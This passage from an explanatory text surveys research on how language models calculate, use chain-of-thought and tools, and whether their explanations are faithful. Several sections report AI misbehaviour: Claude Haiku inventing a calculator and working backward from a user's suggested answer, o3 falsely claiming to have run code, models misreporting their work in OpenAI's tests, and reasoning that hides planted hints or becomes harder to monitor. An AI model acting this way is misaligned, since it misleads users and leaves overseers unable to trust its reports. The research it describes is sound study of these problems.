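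A larger study from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, relied less on such guesses. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions about mathematics, code, general knowledge and other subjects. Some sets came with measured human times, the researchers ran small trials with people for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of real times. The people had a calculator, pencil and paper, while the models had to answer in a fixed format that left no room for written reasoning.

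GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Horizons have doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days, which corresponds to growth by a factor of about 1.4 to 4.5 a year. The estimate was roughly the same when the researchers used only questions with measured human times. They also measured horizons without human times, using the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. By that measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens and the doubling time was 437 days.

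Some of the questions test recall, so the horizon doesn't measure reasoning alone. It may also be too low, because models trained to reason in writing rarely have to give only a short answer.

Ward and colleagues extrapolated their trend to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. AISI's figure covers only mathematics and is based on a different group of people, so the two scales aren't exactly comparable. Even so, 40 minutes is far above what yearly doubling would give for 2026.

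The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to its depth, meaning the number of steps that must be done in order. A person multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper spends a few minutes working out sixteen digit products one after another, whereas a network can compute all sixteen at once. A model with a horizon of 40 minutes may still be unable to recall five or six facts in a row when each depends on the one before, a task that a person with an encyclopaedia would find tedious but easy.

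Part of the growth comes from better prediction. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports from experiments at OpenAI that base models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps, as do models with certain design changes. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. The half-trained model had a total loss of 9.21 on the five tokens of "2 + 2 = 4", which gives a perplexity of 6.3, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens. The link between better prediction and better reasoning without written steps is evidence against treating prediction and calculation as alternatives.

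### What a high score leaves open

The model that scored 98.5 per cent on four-digit products is large enough to store them all in a lookup table. Each product takes about 27 bits, so all 81 million would fit into roughly 600 million of its 397 billion parameters. As with four-digit sums, the greater obstacle to lookup is that ordinary text contains too few examples, although a developer could generate the rest.

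A table of the products of all pairs of five-digit numbers would take about 75 billion parameters, and one for six-digit numbers would take about nine trillion. If a model could multiply random six-digit numbers with high accuracy, storage would therefore be a very hard way to explain it.

Loose heuristics are also a poor explanation. Knowing the rough size and last digit of the answer is enough for 36 + 59, but it leaves an enormous number of candidates for an eight-digit product. If errors in different digits are independent, a model that gets 98.5 per cent of such products completely right must get each digit right about 99.8 per cent of the time. Each middle digit depends on ten or more digit products. A set of rules that achieves this accuracy is close to an algorithm for four-digit multiplication, whatever the individual rules look like.

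Models may not be using a general algorithm for multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues write that most models get over 90 per cent of three-digit products right without working, while five-digit products are beyond frontier models. Random slips in a uniform procedure would not cause such a drop. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. If each carried the same small risk of error, a model that got 98.5 per cent of four-digit products right should get about 98 per cent of five-digit products right.

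The drop has two plausible explanations. The model may have learned a separate procedure for each length and seen too few long products to learn the next one. Or it may have one general procedure that needs more width than the model has, since the 2024 theorem by Feng and colleagues uses a width that grows with the square of the number of digits, and a trained model's width is fixed. Testing five-digit numbers that are mostly zeros, such as 40,003 × 20,100, could help distinguish these explanations. Such numbers need very few digit products, so a general procedure should handle them easily, but one tied to four-digit numbers would not.

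A model's accuracy on arithmetic can't show which intermediate values it uses, however long the numbers are. Finding out requires intervening on those values inside the model, as researchers have done with carries in small transformers. Anyone with enough hardware can try this on Qwen3.5-397B, but only OpenAI can try it on GPT-5.5.

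## What written steps and running code add

Most assistants now write out some working before they answer, and many can also run programs. Both abilities change what the whole system can calculate but leave the model's weights unchanged.

### Text as working memory

Suppose a model with 32 layers computes a partial result in layer 25. Later positions in the text can read that result through attention, but only in the remaining seven layers. If the model writes the result down as a token, the token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and all 32 layers can use it.

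A model can get round the limit on how many steps fit into one pass by writing the steps out. Feng, Zhang and colleagues' 2023 theorem covers nested expressions that a model answers directly. They also proved that a transformer of fixed size can solve such expressions if it writes out the steps.

A model might write out 347 × 286 using partial products, splitting one factor into parts and multiplying the other by each part.

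| What the model writes | What that line requires |
| --- | --- |
| 286 = 200 + 80 + 6 | Splitting a number by its digits |
| 347 × 200 = 69,400 | Three digit products and two zeros |
| 347 × 80 = 27,760 | Three digit products and one zero |
| 347 × 6 = 2,082 | Three digit products |
| 69,400 + 27,760 = 97,160 | One addition |
| 97,160 + 2,082 = 99,242 | One addition |

A model that answers directly must multiply six pairs of digits just to get the hundreds digit right, while no line of the written steps here needs more than three such multiplications. When the model reaches the first addition, attention heads can copy 69,400 and 27,760 from the text, just as they copy the numbers in a question.

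Mistakes also stay in the text. If the model wrongly writes 27,660 on the third line, it can do every later step correctly and still get the wrong answer, 99,142. It may correct the mistake later, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it will.

You can also work out a product column by column, or round and then adjust, as in 49 × 51 = 50² − 1. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested which method two Qwen models favour by measuring the probability the models assigned to a short description of each. Both favoured splitting a factor into parts. Extra training on a single method made the models less accurate, which suggests that they already chose between methods fairly well.

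The layout of written steps can decide whether they help. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained very small transformers to write out the steps for all four arithmetic operations. The layout for multiplication split both factors, so 347 × 286 would become nine products, from 300 × 200 = 60,000 down to 7 × 6 = 42, followed by one line adding all nine. The transformers usually got the small products right and the long addition wrong. Adding nine numbers at once puts most of the difficulty back into a single step. In the development tests, no version got more than 8 per cent of multiplications right.

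For division, Kasliwal first used a layout based on guessing large multiples, then switched to ordinary long division. To divide 3,024 by 6, the network takes 30 and writes 5, brings down the 2 and writes 0, then brings down the 4 to make 24 and writes 4, for an answer of 504. Accuracy rose from 4 per cent in an early test to 86.7 per cent in a larger one. Kasliwal had also changed the order in which the network learned the operations, so the new layout may not account for all of the improvement. Accuracy fell to zero on four-digit numbers of a kind missing from the training data, so the network had not learned a general method of division, even though it wrote out the steps of one.

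### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues introduced the "scratchpad" in 2021, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its final output. In 2022, Wei and colleagues popularised a version that needed no extra training. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, and large models wrote out steps for new problems too. They called the steps a chain of thought.

Reinforcement learning made long chains of thought standard. Developers give a model problems with answers that a program can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Because nobody has to write out solutions, the model can learn from far more problems than people could work through. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known model of this kind, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public.

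*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much written reasoning adds. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each five-letter word in a set. The model then received a list of these words and had to add up their numbers. The researchers looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time.

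None of the models that answered directly could handle more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, handled more than 100. Other reasoning models of 2025 ranged from 120 words (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 2,176 (GPT-5), with Claude Sonnet 4 at 432.

A network could sum many numbers in few sequential steps by adding pairs in parallel. So the gain from written steps shows how much they help models as developers have trained them, not the minimum number of steps the task requires.

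### Stating an algorithm and executing it

A person can explain long division perfectly and still make a mistake on the fortieth digit. The gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out can be much wider in language models, and the best-known evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. You move one disk at a time, never place a disk on a smaller one, and have to get the whole stack onto the third peg. To move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest to the third peg, and move the $n-1$ on top of it. If $M_n$ is the number of moves, then

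$$M_n = 2M_{n-1} + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

The method takes one sentence to state. Executing it takes 31 moves with five disks and 1,023 with ten.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy dropped to about zero. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit.

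Shojaee and colleagues at Apple then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same size. The researchers took this as evidence that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps, and that their abilities don't generalise beyond a certain complexity.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The paper soon attracted rebuttals. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the models had reached limits on answer length, or had cut their answers short to avoid them. One model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long.

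The arithmetic only partly supports this. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a 12-disk solution, while an eight-disk solution needs about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the failures begin well before the real limit and suggests that the models estimate their available space inaccurately. But Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version that the first illegal move with eight disks usually came around move 40 of 255. That is a different failure from stopping early, which leaves the list of moves incomplete.

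Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, had a real flaw. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the test counted every such case as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. They point out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though three pairs can cross in 11 trips.

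*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used only solvable River Crossing puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leave very few legal routes. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard this puzzle is.

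In the Tower of Hanoi tests, the model gave only a few moves at a time, and each new request started from the position it had reached. This removed any problem with long answers, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they began to struggle at four disks, often moving the same disks back and forth indefinitely. Output limits therefore explain little of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, although many of the River Crossing failures occurred because the puzzles were impossible to solve.

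Lawsen asked models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, instead of listing every move themselves. Several models wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate, but the same kinds of model that failed to execute the algorithm for eight or nine disks could write it as a working program.

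This may be why the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, since the models probably had it already. Shojaee and colleagues object that the result was the same for Checker Jumping, a puzzle with a less familiar solution. If they are right that it is less familiar, the main difficulty there was also carrying out the method rather than finding it.

### How small errors add up

As with the carries in a long sum, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects an error completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$, if its errors are independent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes 1,000 steps about 37 per cent of the time. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find how many steps a model can complete with a success rate of $s$:

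$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the number rises to about 693, and at 99.99 per cent to about 6,931. An improvement that would hardly show in a test of single steps can therefore allow a model to complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate.

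Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the same formula gives these chances of a perfect solution.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. They had reasoned in advance that accuracy should fall gradually if a model executes an algorithm and suddenly if it relies on heuristics, so they conclude that the models rely on heuristics.

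But each extra disk doubles the number of moves. In the 99.9 per cent column, accuracy drops from 77 per cent to 2 per cent when four disks are added, although the imaginary model uses the same procedure and has the same error rate throughout. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for the puzzle. Both of their explanations predict a steep fall, at least for this puzzle, so the fall doesn't favour either one.

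The error rate in real models isn't constant, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with ten. At a constant error rate, the first mistake would tend to come equally early in both. The model also typically made its first error around move 40 with eight disks, and at that rate it would often have failed the 31-move puzzle, where its score was nearly perfect. Something about the larger puzzles made individual moves less reliable.

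Sinha and colleagues found one cause in a version of their task where the model received one word at a time and had to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost always right on the first turn. If it had stayed 99 per cent accurate on each turn, it would have had an even chance of completing 69 turns without an error, but its success rate fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

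To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in very large models that did well when a long record contained no mistakes.

The critics' argument about text prediction fits this result unusually well. In ordinary text, a list that already contains many mistakes probably contains more, so a good predictor should expect another. Yet the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue the existing pattern. Alternatively, these models may work out each turn afresh because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the record.

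### A million moves without a mistake

Computer designers can work around unreliable parts by repeating each operation and comparing the results. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in long reasoning.

Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. An outside program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, then accepted it. The program discarded badly formatted or very long answers because these had turned out to be wrong more often.

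If there is only one tempting wrong answer, and the model is right with probability $p$ each time, then the chance that the right answer gets $k$ votes ahead first is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the full run would succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time. Without voting, it would almost certainly fail. In the experiment, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

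The model worked out each move and each new position, using a fixed strategy given in the prompt. The outside program kept the position between calls and counted the votes. The run shows that a small model can apply a rule reliably enough to build a long computation from it when a program organises the work, but not that the model could have organised the work alone.

Voting depends on errors being scattered. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that they are in the Tower of Hanoi, where OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8 per cent of the time on every move with up to 12 disks. They aren't in Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most moves in that puzzle, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Extra votes can't help with those moves, because the wrong answer usually wins.

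The hard moves mostly differed between models, so the puzzle's difficulty alone doesn't explain them. They look more like gaps in what each model has learned than random slips. Pushkin and Abbé got past some of them by asking for the next eight moves instead of one, which gave the model a chance to work through the consequences of a bad move and revise it. With this method, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side, whereas with one move per call it failed beyond 11.

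### Explaining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues proposed a more general account of the gap in 2025. They use the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it, in ways that would be very strange in a person. In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled in a blank in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

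They argue that a few questions are enough to test a student because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a good question reveals most of them. If models go wrong in other ways, they can pass the same exam without the ability that passing would indicate in a person.

This is a good reason not to assume that a model can divide just because it can describe long division correctly, but it explains less about why the model fails. A wrong answer might come from having no working procedure or from executing one unreliably, and the Tower of Hanoi results contain signs of both. Shortening the task is one way to separate these causes. A model that executes a procedure unreliably should do well on short cases, as Claude did with five disks, while a model that can only recite the definition should fail on those too. Rhyming has a further difficulty, because it depends on how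 words sound, which a model can't read off its tokens.

### Changing the numbers in a word problem

Written steps also help little if the model sets the problem up wrongly. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, tested this with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned school word problems from a popular test into templates and generated many versions with different numbers. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on every version.

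Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, reports that changing only the numbers could lower accuracy significantly, and that irrelevant details lowered it by up to 65 per cent in some models. Suppose a problem asks how many apples are in baskets of 30 and 25, and mentions that five of them are small. A model that answers 50 has correctly subtracted five from 55, but the problem didn't call for subtraction. The drop in accuracy with new numbers suggests that the models had partly memorised the original problems or their solutions.

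Ni also tested three model families from 2026 on a wide range of basic number tasks, including arithmetic, comparing decimals and converting fractions, and on the *GSM-Symbolic* problems. Gemini 3 ran at two settings, minimal reasoning and high reasoning. These are the percentages of exactly right answers.

| Model | Number tasks, usual lengths | Number tasks, longer numbers | Word problems | Word problems with an added clause |
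| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 75.7 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5 | 63.4 | 26.4 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4 | 85.0 | 78.2 | 56.3 |

Reasoning helped Gemini most with longer numbers, where accuracy rose by more than 21 points. The gain was about 29 points for tasks that require following a procedure and 9 points for tasks such as comparing numbers or changing their format. On numbers of the usual length, accuracy fell by 6 points. High reasoning used about 21 times as many tokens.

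The figures should be treated with some caution because Ni gives no sample sizes and some of the word-problem results are odd. Claude did better when the problems had an extra clause, and 26.4 per cent is surprisingly low for a leading model on school problems. A fault in how the experiment collected or read the answers could produce such results. The comparison between Gemini's two settings on the number tasks is more useful, because the model and the tasks stayed the same.

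Ni argues that written reasoning cannot correct the error when a model misreads a number because of how the number is split into tokens. That seems too strong, because a model can write the number out one digit at a time and work from that copy, much as DeepSeek-R1 spelled out a word to count its letters.

### What happens in a tool call

A model can also leave the arithmetic to another program. For example, an assistant that can run Python code can use it to calculate 347 × 286.

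1. The software around the model adds a description of the code tool to the model's input, along with the question.
2. The model writes a request, token by token, in an agreed format. It contains a line of code such as `print(347 * 286)`.
3. The software recognises the request, stops the model and passes the code to a Python interpreter.
4. The interpreter multiplies the two numbers on an ordinary processor and returns 99242.
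5. The software adds that result to the text and runs the model again. The model copies the number into its reply.

Here the language model predicts the text of a request and later copies a number from its input, both of which models do well. It does no multiplication itself. The method also removes the problem of long executions, since a loop that runs a million times takes no more tokens to write than one that runs ten times.

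Shojaee and colleagues kept tools out of their experiments for this reason. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and is testing what the student understands. The comparison is fair if the question is what the network can do. But for someone who needs a correct invoice, the assistant and its interpreter are one system.

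Running code removes most arithmetic mistakes, but the formula or the input may still be wrong. If a price has risen by 20 per cent to £347, the old price was 347 ÷ 1.2, or about £289.17. A model that writes `347 * 0.8` instead gets £277.60, which is 20 per cent less than the new price. The model may also type 374 for 347 or miss a note that a table is in thousands. Ni likewise warns that tools still depend on the model to pick out the right quantities and keep track of their units.

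Sometimes the model answers directly without calling the interpreter, and the reply may look the same unless the product displays tool calls. Running code can also give inexact results. Python multiplies whole numbers exactly, but it stores most decimals approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004.

### Proofs that a program can check

A tool can check a model's work as well as do it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether every step follows from the definitions and the steps before it. The proof fails if even one step is invalid, however plausible it looks, and the model can read the error message and try again. A model that produces many wrong attempts can therefore still be part of a system that accepts only valid proofs.

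A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it receives. If someone translates the problem incorrectly, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, just as an interpreter will correctly evaluate the wrong formula. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

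## What a model says about how it got its answer

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then to explain briefly how it got 95. The model replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The attribution graph shows that Haiku had combined a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. The researchers found the same features in this conversation as when they gave the model the sum alone. Part of the reply is close to the truth, since Haiku does have a feature that links a 6 and a 9 to a final 5, and the carry is the only step with no counterpart in the graph.

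Anthropic tentatively suggests that the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, and people usually describe carrying. But no text describes how a network should add in a single forward pass, so the model has to develop its own method. Explaining and adding are therefore separate skills, and they are not compared in ordinary training. Someone who rates the model's explanations can check whether carrying the 1 is a proper way to add, but not whether the network used it.

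The network's design allows an accurate report. While Haiku writes its explanation, attention heads can still read the internal states at the earlier position where it worked out 95. But training does little to teach Haiku to describe those states.

### A square root and a cosine

The researchers also traced what Haiku computed while it wrote out its steps. One problem required the square root of 0.64. Haiku wrote that step down, and the graph contained features for the square root of 64, so in this case the text matched the calculation.

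Another problem required cos(23423). Haiku gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. Anthropic calls this "bullshitting", a term borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that means giving an answer without caring whether it is true.

A third version again required cos(23423), which Haiku then had to multiply by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. The model had done a real calculation, but it was the reverse of the one it wrote out. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so a rough check would not have revealed that Haiku had worked backward from the user's answer.

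To test this reading, the researchers suppressed features in the model itself. Suppressing the features for the user's 4, for the 5, or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. Suppressing those for the result of the division made it less likely to write an 8.

The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's working consistently arrived at whatever the user had suggested. In the square root problem, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always took the square root of 64 to be 8 and ended with the right answer. Anyone can repeat this test without access to the model's internals, and it is good evidence that the suggestion determined the value Haiku gave for the cosine.

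The evidence about the imaginary calculator is weaker, because it depends on not finding a calculation. Attribution graphs capture only a fraction of what the model computes, and the researchers say they can't rule out a calculation they couldn't see. Haiku might, for instance, have favoured certain digits because the cosine of an arbitrary number is more often near 1 or −1 than near 0. The graphs also don't explain why the model used the suggested answer, since the method doesn't trace what determines attention. The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find in these prompts, so the cases don't show how often models work this way.

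### Code that never ran

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported similar behaviour in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no code interpreter during the tests, but it often wrote that it had run Python code. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 gave a number that it said it had tested. The number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 said it had copied the number incorrectly and the real prime was lost. In other conversations it said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro.

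Inventing a tool call is worse than inventing a carrying step in arithmetic. Readers can check the carrying steps themselves, but if a model falsely reports that code produced a number, they may trust the number because of how it was supposedly produced.

Transluce suggested several possible causes:

- Developers had trained o3 with tools, so "I ran this" was often true in training and became false when the tools were missing.
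- Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers gives no credit for admitting that a task is impossible.
- People who rate replies may prefer a confident account that they can't check.
- The software removes o3's reasoning from the conversation after each reply. If a user then asks where a number came from, the model no longer has the text that produced it.

These are hypotheses, and several could be true at once. When OpenAI tested its models on factual questions about people, o3 tended to make more claims overall than o1, both right and wrong. That is consistent with training that favoured giving an answer, but the tests covered facts, not reports about tools.

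Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini some code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. When a model that doesn't reason in writing falsely reports success, they say, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a tendency to please the user or deliberate deception. They looked for the cause in o3-mini's chain of thought, which they read as showing intentional deception. This inference needs some care, because it assumes that the chain of thought accurately records what led to the reply.

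Newer models make fewer false reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks that the company chose because they tempt models to misreport what they did, which tools they had or what they checked. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, each model received a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra did. Both tests left out the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in OpenAI's products.

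Those ratios show an improvement but not how common the problem is in ordinary use. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitoring program flag bad behaviour. The program raised low-severity flags on 13.62 per cent of Astra's tasks and 19.46 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Exaggerated reports of success are a typical example, but the flags cover many other behaviours.

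### Planting an influence

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps correspond to the reasoning the model used. They can't trace a model's internals through thousands of tokens of reasoning, so in most studies they add something to the question that is meant to sway the answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

A model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models some prompts in which the right answer to every worked example was option A. This pushed the models towards A on the next question, and they wrote plausible reasons for that choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

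*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a particular wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the answer as influenced and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning text depended on the hint. The share of influenced answers judged to have such reasoning ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently score higher.

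Young also scored the same texts using a second method. A program counted a text as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and a panel of three models judged the rest. The two methods often disagreed.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
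| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The 43-point gap for the professor hint probably comes from texts that mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Whether such a text is faithful depends on how strictly one defines "faithful", so a model's percentage means little without the definition used. The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Chen and colleagues' study, and Young notes that the new hints were more explicit.

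Many products show users only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. Young searched for key phrases and found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement of the influence on the answer, compared with only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress this acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but the user misses the influence either way.

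Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. If a model answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", at least one of its arguments must be wrong, and it may have produced both to support an answer it was already likely to give. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists such contradictions among the signs of unfaithful reasoning, and finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others but not entirely faithful.

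Tests that plant hints mainly detect reasons that a model writes after it has settled on an answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes other ways that text can be unfaithful. A model might need the extra tokens for its computation even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can test for this by altering or deleting steps and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A model might also hide information in its exact choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the text should make its answers worse. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers publishes results from a full set of such tests.

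### People misreport their reasons too

People also often fail to mention what influenced them. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. A model does much the same when it favours option A because of the pattern in its examples and then gives other reasons.

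Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by applying common beliefs about what makes people act, instead of observing their own minds. Anthropic gives a similar account of why the model says it carried the 1. The comparison makes the model's mistake less strange, but it doesn't make the model's explanations more reliable. It also fits written arithmetic poorly, since a person who adds two numbers in columns does each step deliberately and can usually say what it was.

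One of their arguments was that outsiders could guess the causes about as well as the people involved. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made a similar comparison with 18 language models. A model read, for example, a description of a patient, predicted whether the patient had heart disease, and explained why. Five other models then had to predict its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If $A$ is the predictors' accuracy, the score for the explanation is

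$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. If an explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for instance, it would score 9/30, or 30 per cent. The models' actual scores ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, so their explanations did contain information about how they would behave.

Some explanations were badly misleading, though. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again sparing the women. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

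To test whether the models had special information about themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The average score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent in the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3.0 points in the other families. An explanation from another family was therefore about nine-tenths as useful as the model's own.

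The researchers take the remaining advantage as evidence of introspection. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first, so it can't come only from a model rereading its own text. But it could arise without the model observing a particular calculation. A model whose weights give age a lot of importance might both use age in its prediction and mention it in its explanation, because the same weights produce both.

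Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly by adding the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is a real ability, since the text of the conversation gave no clue to the concept, but it fails far too often to be reliable.

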